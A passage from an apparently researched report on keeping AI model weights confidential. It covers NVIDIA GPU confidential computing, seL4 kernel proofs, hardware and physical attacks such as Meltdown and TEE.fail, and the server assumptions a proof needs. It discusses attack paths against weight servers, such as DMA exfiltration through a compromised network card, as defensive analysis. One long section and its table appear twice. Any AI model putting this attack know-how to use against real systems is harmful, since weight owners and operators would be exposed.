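The weights then travel through a *staging buffer*, a region of main memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all reach. Software in the virtual machine encrypts each piece before placing it there. A copy engine fetches the piece, decrypts it, checks that nobody has changed it, and writes it to the protected part of GPU memory. The copy engine also encrypts whatever leaves that part. The GPU's computing units can reach only protected memory, so a faulty GPU program can't write plaintext weights anywhere else.

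This is an information-flow policy in hardware, with the copy engine as the intermediary. Like any such policy, it has limits, and here the software in the virtual machine holds the keys and can decrypt whatever the GPU returns. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who takes over the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too.

The next generation of GPUs, Blackwell, can work without the staging buffer if the processor also supports this. The two chips then encrypt traffic in the link hardware, and the GPU exchanges data directly with the virtual machine. This is faster, but it adds the GPU to the trusted area, so the virtual machine's private memory depends more on the GPU behaving correctly.

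Some ordinary features don't work in confidential mode. The GPU turns off its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing, and limits the management controller to basic information about the card's health. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes also list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible. Without it, network adapters can't read the weights from GPU memory, but servers that share a model lose a fast way to exchange data.

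### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

The main data-centre GPUs of the Hopper and Blackwell generations do not encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. Jain and colleagues, who cover both generations, say more explicitly that the hardware controls who may read HBM but doesn't encrypt its contents. They give speed as the reason, since the GPU rereads the weights for every step.

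The introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) instead describes the weights as encrypted the whole time, including in GPU memory. But the paper studies speed and does not examine security, and its own list of what the system encrypts includes the links to the processor and between GPUs, but not the memory. The introduction's description is probably too broad.

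NVIDIA states in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, encrypts traffic between the GPU and that memory. It makes no such statement in the entry for the B200, which uses HBM. So Jain and colleagues are right about Blackwell GPUs with HBM, but not about every Blackwell product.

The difference reflects a judgement about physical attacks. Someone could probe the wiring between a GPU and separate memory chips on a circuit board. But HBM is inside the GPU's package, and Gu and colleagues say that opening the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that two earlier research systems, Graviton and Honeycomb, also trust GPU memory because it shares a package with the processor that uses it.

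Encrypting HBM would protect the weights from someone who reads the memory chips directly. The GPU would still contain plaintext weights, because it would have to decrypt them before every calculation. It would also decrypt them for any program that its page tables wrongly allow to read them, so the access controls would be just as important as they are now.

| | Hopper | Blackwell with HBM | Rubin |
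|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the processor | encrypted | encrypted | encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | not encrypted | encrypted | encrypted |
| GPUs in one protected system | up to 8 | up to 8 | 72 |
| GPU memory | access control only | access control only | "protected", method unclear |

In the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs, the data between them travels unencrypted, as Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm. This matters for any model too large for a single GPU. According to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting the link between GPUs at close to full speed. The software took longer to arrive, and in August 2025 NVIDIA still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine.

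NVIDIA says Rubin, its newest generation, is in full production. VentureBeat reports that the rack-sized Rubin system encrypts every bus and the whole NVLink network across 72 GPUs and 36 processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds that the system protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". This protection could be encryption or access control, so a customer who cares about physical attacks should ask which.

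### What an outside analysis found

Gu and colleagues also tested how well confidential mode protects the traffic between the virtual machine and an H100. They identified six paths that data can take and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

| Path | What it carries | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the control processor | requests and replies | contents encrypted, but most headers readable and changeable |
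| Transfers by the control processor | small pieces of memory | encrypted, but timing can reveal the size |
| Memory faults | reports of invalid accesses | encrypted, but the host can see when one occurs |
| Unified memory | pages that move between processor and GPU | most structures protected, some control data exposed |
| Memory clearing | commands to erase freed pages | signed but readable, with unprotected completion signals |
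| CUDA | weights, other user data and GPU programs | unknown, because the software is closed |

None of these findings exposes the contents of the weights. But the weights take the last path, which Gu and colleagues could not examine in the same way as the others. They saw the CUDA software request the expected keys and inferred from this how it protects large transfers. This is reasonable evidence that the software encrypts the weights, but it is far from a proof of functional correctness.

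The exposed headers and timings are storage and timing channels in the sense of the first section. The host would learn little about the weight values from them, because two models with the same layout but different values will mostly produce transfers of the same sizes. It could learn about the layout, since models with different layouts will produce different transfers. A noninterference theorem for this link would therefore have to list the layout as a permitted release, much as Komodo's proof treats the layout of an enclave as public.

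Memory clearing has a different kind of weakness, because the host can interfere with the signal that tells the driver a page has been erased. If the driver relies on a false signal, it may reuse memory before it has been erased. The signature on the commands stops the host from changing what the GPU erases, but it doesn't prove to the driver that the GPU has finished.

Gu and colleagues also checked the firewall by reading the GPU's whole 16 MB register window from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero. Another 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA needs to leave a few registers open so the host can manage the card, but it has not published what most of them do. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the 1,042 readable registers are harmless, and they asked NVIDIA to explain them. Anyone modeling this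 GPU in a proof assistant would face the same difficulty, because they would need to specify what each readable register contains and what it depends on.

### The cost in speed

Measured slowdowns range from under 1% to more than a third. They depend more on the software and on how often the processor sends the GPU new work than on the encryption.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of two models on a rented H100. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15% and 17% and increased the delay before the first word of an answer by 22% and 28%. The paper gives the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, confidential figure. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger overheads on an H200, though these shrank as the server handled more requests together.

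| Hardware | Model | Throughput in confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% lower | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% lower | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | overhead of 63%, falling to 35% with larger batches | Schambach and colleagues |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | less than 1% lower with modified software | Asad and Grunseid |
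| 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | about 1.5% lower | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | about 3% lower | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 1.0% to 7.5% lower | NVIDIA |

The two studies with the lowest figures come from companies with an interest in the result. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but its own table lists losses of 5% or more in several settings. Still, Asad and Grunseid explain the differences in enough detail for others to check.

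In tests on a single GPU, most of the slowdown came from the encrypted command channel. Sending the GPU one piece of work took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. The test program sent 181 pieces for each step of an answer, which made a step 2.4 times slower. Recording the whole step once and having the GPU replay it with a single command cut the slowdown to 4%. Standard inference software that doesn't do this, or that waits for the GPU after every word, can lose 30% to 40% of its performance.

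Encrypting traffic between GPUs also takes time. This slows training more than inference, and the same study found a loss of 10% to 13% when training on eight B200s. Loading weights is a smaller problem. The encrypted link carried about 10 GB per second for each GPU, so loading 100 GB of weights onto a GPU would take about ten seconds, and a server does this only when it starts or changes models.

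Jain and colleagues cite slowdowns of 10% to 20% as a reason most inference runs without confidential mode. The Blackwell measurements suggest that a company serving a large model can now avoid most of that slowdown by tuning its software.

### Who might try to take the weights

The kernel proofs assume that attackers act only through software running on the machine. seL4's theorem allows every program to be malicious, but it assumes that the hardware is physically secure and that the people who set up the system are honest. These assumptions suit a flight computer or a military radio in a guarded place, but they are harder to justify for valuable model weights, whose owner often rents servers in somebody else's building.

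The best-known scale for this threat comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer's defences can stop:

- level 1: amateurs
- level 2: professionals who attack whatever is easy
- level 3: criminal groups and insiders
- level 4: ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations
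- level 5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

A kernel proof is useful at every level, because all of these attackers use software flaws. From level 3 upwards, however, it does not cover an increasingly important part of the threat, because an insider may have a legitimate password and a state may be able to reach the building, the staff or the suppliers.

In later work, Jain and colleagues describe three positions from which such attackers might reach a GPU's data: another customer's virtual machine or host, another customer's GPU on the same fast network, and physical access to the server. In each case the attacker gets raw bytes from memory or from a link without touching the inference program. Jain and colleagues argue that these bytes are enough to recover the weights, because inference software stores the weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in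 a predictable order.

CloakLM scatters and shuffles the weights in GPU memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. Its stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". Shuffling would not help prove noninterference, because shuffled weights still differ from one model to another and an observer could still tell two runs apart. It may still delay a thief who has only a partial copy.

GPU confidential computing assumes a stronger attacker than the kernel proofs do in one respect. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacker in its threat model can control the host's operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware, record and change traffic on the links, replace the GPU's firmware, and remove the GPU from the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and attacks that only stop the service. A level 5 attacker might well attempt a sophisticated physical attack.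 The next section covers past physical attacks on confidential hardware.

| | seL4's theorem | GPU confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile programs on the machine | all of them, outside the kernel | all of them, outside the confidential virtual machine |
| Hostile operator of the host | excluded | included |
| Tapping the links | excluded | included |
| Opening the chip package | excluded | excluded |
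| Evidence | machine-checked proof | design, tests and NVIDIA's signature |

Neither column covers a person with authority inside the virtual machine. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across a cluster. Schambach and colleagues point out that its administrators can normally enter a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. Attestation doesn't reveal this, because the software is what the owner approved. Their system, EnclaveX, gives the decryption key only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and it disables the functions that copy a program's memory to a file. In their tests, EnclaveX was not measurably slower than confidential mode alone.

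### Formal work on GPU isolation

Some researchers have applied formal methods to GPUs, but to smaller questions than the confidentiality of weights. *SAGE* (2022) establishes trust in a GPU that has no confidential mode. An enclave on the processor has the GPU compute a checksum, which shows that the GPU is running the expected code, and the two then agree on a key. *SAGE* models this key exchange in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of cryptographic protocols, and verifies that the exchange is secure.

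The proof assumes that the checksum provides a short-lived secret. Whether it does depends on the GPU's hardware, which the proof doesn't model. The proof corresponds to the second of the four stages in NVIDIA's confidential mode. It doesn't cover page tables, copy engines, freed memory or what happens to data after the GPU decrypts it.

Graviton, a design from 2018, is closer to something the methods in this report could handle. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) describes its monitor, which runs on the GPU, records which program owns each page of GPU memory and tracks every change to the GPU's page tables. The driver can request memory but can't access protected pages itself. Komodo divides work between the operating system and its monitor in the same way. One could state the same kind of theorem for Graviton, that whatever the driver requests, one program's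 pages have no effect on what another program can see.

Graviton needs a change to the GPU's command processor, and Gu and colleagues note that Graviton's developers could test it only by emulation. Honeycomb avoids new hardware by analysing each GPU program before it runs. It checks the programs rather than the GPU, so it still relies on the GPU to execute them as expected.

NVIDIA can change its hardware and firmware, and it may have verified parts of them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that "immutability and formal verification provide the foundation" for a root of trust, the component on which all later checks depend. They don't say which code or property they mean. Even a complete proof of that component would show only that the GPU starts the right firmware. To prove that the firmware then keeps one program's weights from another, someone would need its source code or a precise model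 of its behaviour. Gu and colleagues had to use patents and recorded traffic to infer even how the GPU's processors divide their work.

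## What has gone wrong outside the proofs?

Murray and colleagues, who proved seL4's confidentiality theorem, note that new attacks have broken many published security proofs. They give three possible causes: the proof is logically invalid, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the property proved is weaker than people thought. There is now enough experience with verified systems to see roughly how much trouble each has caused.

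### Seventeen years of a verified kernel

If the proof were invalid, the kernel would eventually do something the theorem rules out. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. The developers run hundreds of tests for every change, and users have deployed the kernel for more than a decade. The Foundation has an interest in reporting no defects, but the code and proofs are public, and anyone who found a counterexample would become well known.

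The same page reports small defects in every class of code that the proofs assume to be correct, including boot code and the parts that depend on the compiler or the hardware. This fits the seL4 Foundation's advice that anyone worried about the proof should worry about the assumptions instead, because they are "much more likely to cause problems".

The count of zero leaves out leaks present in both the specification and the code, such as seL4's channel through deleted capabilities. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

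People who know the confidentiality theorem only by name can also misapply it. Someone who reads that seL4 "enforces confidentiality" and runs the inference program and a web server in the same partition gets no protection from the theorem, even though the proof is correct.

### Where seL4's flaws have been

The seL4 project's release notes list the configurations each security flaw affects, so readers can check whether any flaw contradicted a proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* and *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), and the notes for version 16.0.0, describe the main flaws fixed between July 2024 and July 2026.

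| Fixed in | Flaw | Worst effect | Why no proof ruled it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | interrupt sent to a virtual CPU that no thread is using | crash | multicore Arm with hypervisor mode is unverified |
| 14.0.0 | wrong bookkeeping for virtual CPUs | crash | x86 virtualisation is unverified |
| 16.0.0 | jump to an address that an attacker chooses | full control of the kernel | x86 virtualisation is unverified |
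| 16.0.0 | cache maintenance on a page that is no longer mapped | crash | the proof assumes that cache operations are harmless |
| 16.0.0 | register PAR_EL1 not switched properly | one thread overwrites another's value | the proof assumes that context switching is correct |

The third flaw is the worst for a weight server. A malicious virtual machine monitor and its guest could together make the kernel run their code, and could then read all of main memory. The flaw was in versions 13.0.0 to 15.0.0, so it went unfixed for about two years. It affected only 64-bit guests on x86 processors with virtualisation switched on, but someone who wanted to run ordinary Linux and a GPU driver on seL4 today would probably choose this configuration.

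The last two flaws affected verified configurations. A program could trigger the cache flaw by mapping a page and a page table, removing the page table, and then asking for cache maintenance on the page. The seL4 Foundation rates this flaw as critical because the kernel tried to access an unmapped address and the whole system crashed. It attributes the flaw to the proof's assumption that cache operations don't affect the kernel's behaviour. But the kernel also failed to check whether the page was still mapped, so one could equally attribute the flaw to the code and say that the assumption kept the proof from detecting it. The number of defects in a verified kernel therefore depends partly on what one counts as verified code.

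For confidentiality, the PAR_EL1 flaw is somewhat worse than its medium rating suggests. If a thread in W can overwrite a value that a thread in C later reads, W can send C a message, which the policy forbids. If this worked at every switch, with 100 switches a second and 64 bits each time, the channel would carry 800 bytes a second. Sending 100 GB of weights would take about four years, but sending a 256-bit key for the stored weights would take four switches. The real channel was harder to use because it needed careful timing and worked only between threads running with a guest operating system's privileges.

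Proof work uncovered some of the other faults. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026) completed the functional correctness proof of seL4's configuration for real-time systems on RISC-V. According to the notes for version 16.0.0, this proof and the unfinished one for 64-bit Arm exposed a number of the issues fixed in that release. The code came from the same project and went through its tests, but they had not caught these issues.

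### The 2026 audit

seL4 version 17.0.0 followed later in 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes it as devoted to fixing unverified configurations and auditing the code that the proofs don't cover in verified ones. The release contains security-relevant changes, and the Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. The announcement doesn't name the affected components or rate the flaws, so it's unclear from the announcement whether any of them could have exposed another program's data.

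It does say that the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel "that the formal proofs do not make guarantees about". By the Foundation's account, then, no proved statement turned out to be false. This is limited evidence for the proofs, because the audit targeted the unproved code. An audit that spent as much effort on the proved code and found no flaws there would be stronger evidence.

The audit was part of a much larger search. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November its models had led to the disclosure of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94% of them. Some reports went to maintainers without this review, so the 5,087 may include false alarms. Maintainers had patched 629 of the vulnerabilities.

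The published cases include several in Linux and one in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines. The Firecracker flaw could let a guest make the host access memory out of bounds. A weight server depends on a lot of software like this. Attackers with similar models can also search it for flaws, and the small share patched so far suggests that finding flaws is currently faster than fixing them.

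### Bugs in verified distributed systems

The best-known independent test of verified software is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems for keeping data consistent across several computers. Their proofs were about correct results, not confidentiality, so the study provides no direct evidence about information leaks. It is still relevant because both kinds of proof depend on specifications, tools and unverified code around the verified part.

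The researchers reviewed the code, tested it and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others returned incorrect results to clients. Faria's mailing-list message *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) quotes the paper on where they were:

- in the specifications, which did not always describe what users would expect
- in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and network
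- in auxiliary tools.

None was in the verified protocols, although the researchers had spent more than eight months looking for bugs there.

These places correspond closely to Murray and colleagues' causes. A wrong specification makes the theorem guarantee less than readers think. A bug in the shim layer makes an assumption false. A faulty tool can be the most troubling of the three, because developers may believe they have a proof when the tool has reported success on a failed check. The solver-based kernels in this report are more exposed to this problem because they rely on more unverified tools than seL4's main theorems do.

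On a weight server, the closest thing to a shim layer is the software that passes data between the verified kernel, the GPU driver and the GPU. Each of these three is built on assumptions about the others, and the kernel's proof can check only the kernel's side.

### Hardware that broke the assumption

All the proofs in this report assume that the processor behaves as their model describes. In January 2018, researchers published the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which made this assumption doubtful for most server processors.

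To save time, a processor executes instructions before determining whether they should run, and discards the results if they shouldn't. On processors vulnerable to Meltdown, a program could read data from the kernel's memory and use it briefly before the processor blocked the access. The processor discarded the result, but a trace remained in the cache. The program could then work out the data by timing its own memory accesses. Spectre causes a victim program to leave such traces of its own secrets.

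Neither attack depends on a bug in the kernel. On a processor vulnerable to Meltdown, a hostile program can read the memory of a perfectly verified kernel while the kernel does everything its specification says, so the proof of functional correctness still holds. A confidentiality theorem would also still hold, but only for a model in which the processor does not leak data this way. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* lists mitigations for both attacks on x86 from version 9.0.0 onwards.

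Spectre has been a long-term problem. LWN lists better control over x86 Spectre mitigations among the significant features of Linux 6.17, released in 2025. Enclaves were vulnerable to related attacks. In 2018, researchers used one called Foreshadow to read the memory of SGX enclaves and extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Intel responded with microcode updates and changed the design of later processors.

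In 2025, several university groups published physical attacks on confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts these machines' main memory so that someone with access to the memory modules sees only ciphertext. The groups placed a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, which let them record or redirect the encrypted traffic. On these processors, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processors also don't check whether the data they read back is current, so someone who controls the traffic can replay old values.

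Battering RAM, a physical attack on older memory, used a device that cost about $50. TEE.fail used equipment that cost less than $1,000 and worked on the DDR5 memory of current servers. It extracted attestation keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections for confidential virtual machines, and showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs as well. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop such physical attacks.

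The replies are consistent with what the companies had promised, but they leave the owner of model weights with a serious problem. The owner sends the decryption key to any machine that passes attestation, so an attacker with a stolen attestation key can get the decryption key by making an unprotected machine appear to pass, without touching a GPU's memory chips. One compromised server anywhere may be enough, unless the owner also checks which machine is responding. The Komodo paper assumed that encrypting memory would be enough if an attacker could tamper with the memory chips, but the memory in these attacks was encrypted.

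The difference in how vendors respond to software attacks and physical attacks matters more than the attacks' technical details. Vendors have usually shipped repairs for processor flaws that software can exploit, with some loss of speed. For attacks that need a person in the server room, they have so far mostly said that securing the room is someone else's responsibility.

### Before the kernel starts

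Proofs about a running kernel also assume that the machine started correctly. On a server, a lot of firmware runs before the kernel's own boot code, most of it based on the open-source project EDK II. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports that the company found a flaw in EDK II with an internal research model and helped to patch it. The fix could take months to reach machines in use. Attackers who control the firmware may be able to change the kernel before it runs, and a proof about the original code wouldn't apply to the changed code.

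A few days later, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on four ways of using AI to find *logic bugs*, in which a program makes a wrong decision without necessarily corrupting memory. The tests found flaws in macOS, eBPF (which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel), the Rust compiler and Caliptra, an open design for a hardware root of trust.

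The last two are components that proofs rely on. AWS's proof for the Nitro Isolation Engine assumes that the Rust compiler works correctly, and attestation assumes the same of the root of trust. A compiler flaw may not affect a given program, and nothing indicates that this one affected the Nitro engine. But the assumption that the compiler has no bugs is now known to be false, so we can only hope that none of them affects this code.

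### What the missing bugs are worth

One could conclude from this record that a proof only moves the problem, because attackers will turn to whatever it leaves out. One could also argue that almost no other software has gone so long without a known bug, and that this is strong evidence that the proofs work.

The evidence about the verified code itself favors the optimist. The fairest comparison may be with a compiler. Researchers used a program named Csmith to generate test programs and ran them through many C compilers, including CompCert, the verified compiler that the CertiKOS group extended. In a passage that the Foundation quotes, they report that CompCert lacked a class of bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested. As of early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent searching, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith had found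 no wrongly translated code.

Small size alone doesn't explain seL4's record. Heiser (2026), who led the group that created seL4, points to critical vulnerabilities in systems built on commercial microkernels, including QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. Komodo's small unverified prototype had critical bugs too. seL4's unverified configurations share much of their code with the verified ones, and the Foundation says they have fewer defects than normal software, but not zero. They also contain harder features, such as multicore support and virtualisation, so the lack of a proof probably accounts for only part of the difference between them and the verified configurations.

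Fonseca and colleagues compare the verified protocols with unverified systems that had many known protocol bugs. Jones (2017), replying to Faria's message, makes a good objection to this kind of comparison. He would rather compare the verified protocols with systems checked by other techniques for the same effort. Without that comparison, the record shows that proofs can produce very reliable code, but not that they do so with the least effort. For confidentiality, though, it is hard to identify an alternative technique, since tests can compare only some pairs of runs.

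The pessimist's claim that attackers will go around a verified kernel is harder to check. Developers, auditors and researchers found the flaws in this section, and none of the sources describes a thief who gave up on a verified kernel and attacked the firmware instead. There is good reason to believe the claim without such a case, because attackers look for the easiest way in, and a verified kernel would be a small part of what there is to attack on a GPU server. Cheap automated bug-finding makes the other parts easier to attack, though it also helps defenders who can keep up with the bugs it finds to repair them.

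An owner who runs a verified kernel should therefore focus any additional testing on what the proofs don't cover. Fonseca and colleagues found their 16 bugs with ordinary code review and tests, and the seL4 developers already test the assumed parts, such as cache operations, more intensively than the proved ones. Even so, the cache flaw that crashed 32-bit Arm systems was in every earlier version of seL4.

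## Which assumptions could hold on a host with plaintext weights?

The owner of a model can make some of the assumptions behind a kernel proof true by setting up the server to meet them. Others require proofs that nobody has finished, and a few are false on a machine with a GPU.

Suppose the owner has a whole server with several GPUs and uses it only to serve one model. Three domains share the work:

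- The *loader* decrypts the weight file and puts the weights into a buffer in main memory.
- The *GPU domain* contains the inference program and the GPU driver, and probably a complete Linux system to support them. It copies the weights from the buffer to the GPUs and computes the answers.
- The *front end* controls the network card. It receives prompts and encrypted weight files, and it sends out answers.

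These three domains correspond to W, I and C in the earlier example. Information may flow from the loader to the GPU domain, but not directly from the loader to the front end. It may also flow from the GPU domain to the front end, and from the front end to both of the others. The design treats the front end as hostile because an attacker on the network will probably reach it first.

The kernel is seL4, because its theorem allows for an intermediary and its assumptions are public. The table uses four verdicts. "Configuration" means the owner can make the assumption true by how they set up the machine. "Existing proofs" means researchers have proved the point for a real kernel, but someone would have to adapt the proof to this kernel and processor. "New model and proof" means an important part of the hardware or software has no suitable model yet. "Fails" means the assumption is false on this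 host.

| Assumption | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct initial setup | existing proofs | a verified program can distribute the capabilities, so far on 32-bit Arm |
| Correct boot | new model and proof | proofs cover some kernels' start-up code, but not a server's firmware |
| Correct compiler | existing proofs | a tool checks seL4's binary, but not yet on server processors |
| Correct assembly code | existing proofs | proofs about other kernels cover theirs |
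| One processor core | new model and proof | one core would hold up the GPUs, and the theorem doesn't cover memory shared between cores |
| Only timer interrupts | configuration | drivers can poll, which costs throughput |
| No DMA | fails | GPUs and network cards depend on it |
| No communication through devices | configuration | each device can belong to one domain, if an IOMMU confines it |
| No timing channels | fails | domains on one processor share caches |
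| No physical access | configuration | only in a guarded room that the owner controls; fails on a rented server |
| Only acceptable releases | new model and proof | the theorem doesn't limit what the GPU domain puts into its answers |

### Getting to the right starting state

seL4's theorem applies only if the capabilities match the intended policy when the domains start to run. Boyton, in *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel*, calls hand-written setup code tedious and error-prone, and presents a verified program that does the job from a formal description of the desired state. Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, deal with the step before that. The Microkit is a tool for building seL4 systems with a fixed structure, and they verified how it translates a developer's system description into seL4's access rights.

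The owner could therefore describe the three domains in one file and rely on proofs for most of the rest. But so far the seL4 Foundation lists verified initialisation for only one configuration, on a 32-bit Arm board. The description also has to match what the owner intended, because a verified initialiser will set up whatever access it specifies, even if that lets the front end read the loader's buffer.

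The seL4 proofs leave out boot code and assembly, but a proof can cover both. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved a theorem about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. The theorem holds from the first instruction after power-on. It covers the 8,725 machine instructions of the finished binary, including the boot code and assembly, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

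Their proof assumes that the right kernel is in memory when the machine powers on. On a server, a large amount of firmware has to put it there. In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts, Weidinger, of the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes one way to reduce this code. The project runs seL4 inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, and replaces the usual EDK II firmware and GRUB 2 bootloader with a minimal bootloader named qboot. Using qboot leaves the owner with less code to trust, but it doesn't prove that the remaining code is correct, and AMD's own firmware still has to work. The developers are still working on remote attestation.

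### Fixed channels and polling drivers

The theorem requires that no channel between domains closes while the host is running. This suits a weight server, because the same three domains exchange the same kinds of data until someone shuts the machine down. The owner can restart the host to change anything. Domains also can't pass capabilities to each other, so the loader can't hand its memory to the GPU domain, but it can send a large model in pieces through a fixed buffer.

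Before the owner releases the key that decrypts the weights, the loader has to send signed evidence of which software is running, and the signature depends on a secret. Sending this evidence creates a flow from the loader to the front end, which the policy forbids. The simplest solution is to fetch the key during setup, before the theorem starts to apply. The code that fetches it is then part of the trusted computing base, but it can finish and be removed before the first prompt arrives.

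The requirement that only the timer may cause interrupts reduces performance more. A GPU normally sends an interrupt when it finishes a piece of work. Without that interrupt, the driver has to keep checking whether the work is done, and it can check only while its own domain is running. Suppose the three domains take turns on one core for 5 ms each, and the GPUs need 22 ms to compute the next word of every answer they are working on. If the GPU domain starts this step at 0 ms, its second slice ends at 20 ms, before the GPUs finish, and the driver detects the result only when the third slice begins at 30 ms. The GPUs are then idle for 8 of the 30 ms, or 27% of the time. The driver could avoid most of this idle time by giving the GPUs several steps in advance. Shorter slices would also help, but the kernel would have to switch domains more often.

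## Which assumptions could hold on a host with plaintext weights?

A model's owner can make some of the assumptions behind a kernel proof true by setting up the server appropriately. Others require proofs that nobody has finished, and a few are false on a machine with a GPU.

Suppose the owner has a whole server with several GPUs and uses it only to serve one model. Three domains share the work:

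- The *loader* decrypts the weight file and puts the weights into a buffer in main memory.
- The *GPU domain* contains the inference program and the GPU driver, and probably a complete Linux system to support them. It copies the weights from the buffer to the GPUs and computes the answers.
- The *front end* controls the network card. It receives prompts and encrypted weight files, and it sends out answers.

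They correspond to W, I and C in the earlier example. Information may flow from the loader to the GPU domain, and from the front end to both of the others. It may also flow from the GPU domain to the front end, but not directly from the loader to the front end. An attacker on the network will probably reach the front end first, so the design treats it as hostile.

This section uses seL4 as the kernel because its theorem allows for an intermediary and its assumptions are public. The table gives each assumption one of four verdicts. "Configuration" means the owner can make the assumption true by how they set up the machine. "Existing proofs" means researchers have proved the point for a real kernel, but someone would have to adapt the proof to this kernel and processor. "New model and proof" means an important part of the hardware or software has no suitable model yet. "Fails" means the assumption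 is false on this host.

| Assumption | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct initial setup | existing proofs | a verified program can distribute the capabilities, so far on 32-bit Arm |
| Correct boot | new model and proof | proofs cover some kernels' start-up code, but not a server's firmware |
| Correct compiler | existing proofs | a tool checks seL4's binary, but not yet on server processors |
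| Correct assembly code | existing proofs | proofs about other kernels cover theirs |
| One processor core | new model and proof | one core would hold up the GPUs, and the theorem doesn't cover memory shared between cores |
| Only timer interrupts | configuration | drivers can poll, which costs throughput |
| No DMA | fails | GPUs and network cards depend on it |
| No communication through devices | configuration | each device can belong to one domain, if an IOMMU confines it |
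| No timing channels | fails | domains on one processor share caches |
| No physical access | configuration | only in a guarded room that the owner controls; fails on a rented server |
| Only acceptable releases | new model and proof | the theorem doesn't limit what the GPU domain puts into its answers |

### Getting to the right starting state

seL4's theorem applies only if the capabilities match the intended policy when the domains start to run. Boyton, in *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel*, calls hand-written setup code tedious and error-prone, and presents a verified program that does the job from a formal description of the desired state. Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, deal with the step before that. The Microkit is a tool for building seL4 systems with a fixed structure, and they verified how it translates a developer's system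 description into seL4's access rights.

The owner could therefore describe the three domains in one file and rely on proofs for most of the rest. But so far the seL4 Foundation lists verified initialisation for only one configuration, on a 32-bit Arm board. The description also has to match what the owner intended, because a verified initialiser will set up whatever access it specifies, even if that lets the front end read the loader's buffer.

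Giving each domain its own core would remove the wait, but the theorem covers only one core. Running a separate copy of seL4 on each core would come closest to that single-core case. It would also avoid the shared kernel lock, which can add around 50% overhead to critical kernel operations, according to an abstract by Zhu of UNSW Sydney published by the seL4 Foundation. Someone would still have to extend the model to cover other cores' writes to shared memory. Neutrality, the cloud company that wants to start seL4 on servers, may do some of this work. The seL4 Foundation says the company is building a platform named Atoll that extends seL4's correctness proof to run different customers' workloads on commodity hardware. If finished, such a proof could settle several rows of the table.

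### What would replace the ban on DMA?

The ban on DMA no longer holds once the host has a GPU or a network card. Suppose an attacker has taken over the front end, which is allowed to write to the network card's registers. The attacker can write the address of the loader's buffer to those registers and start a transfer. The card then reads the plaintext weights from main memory and sends them out, without any call that the kernel could refuse.

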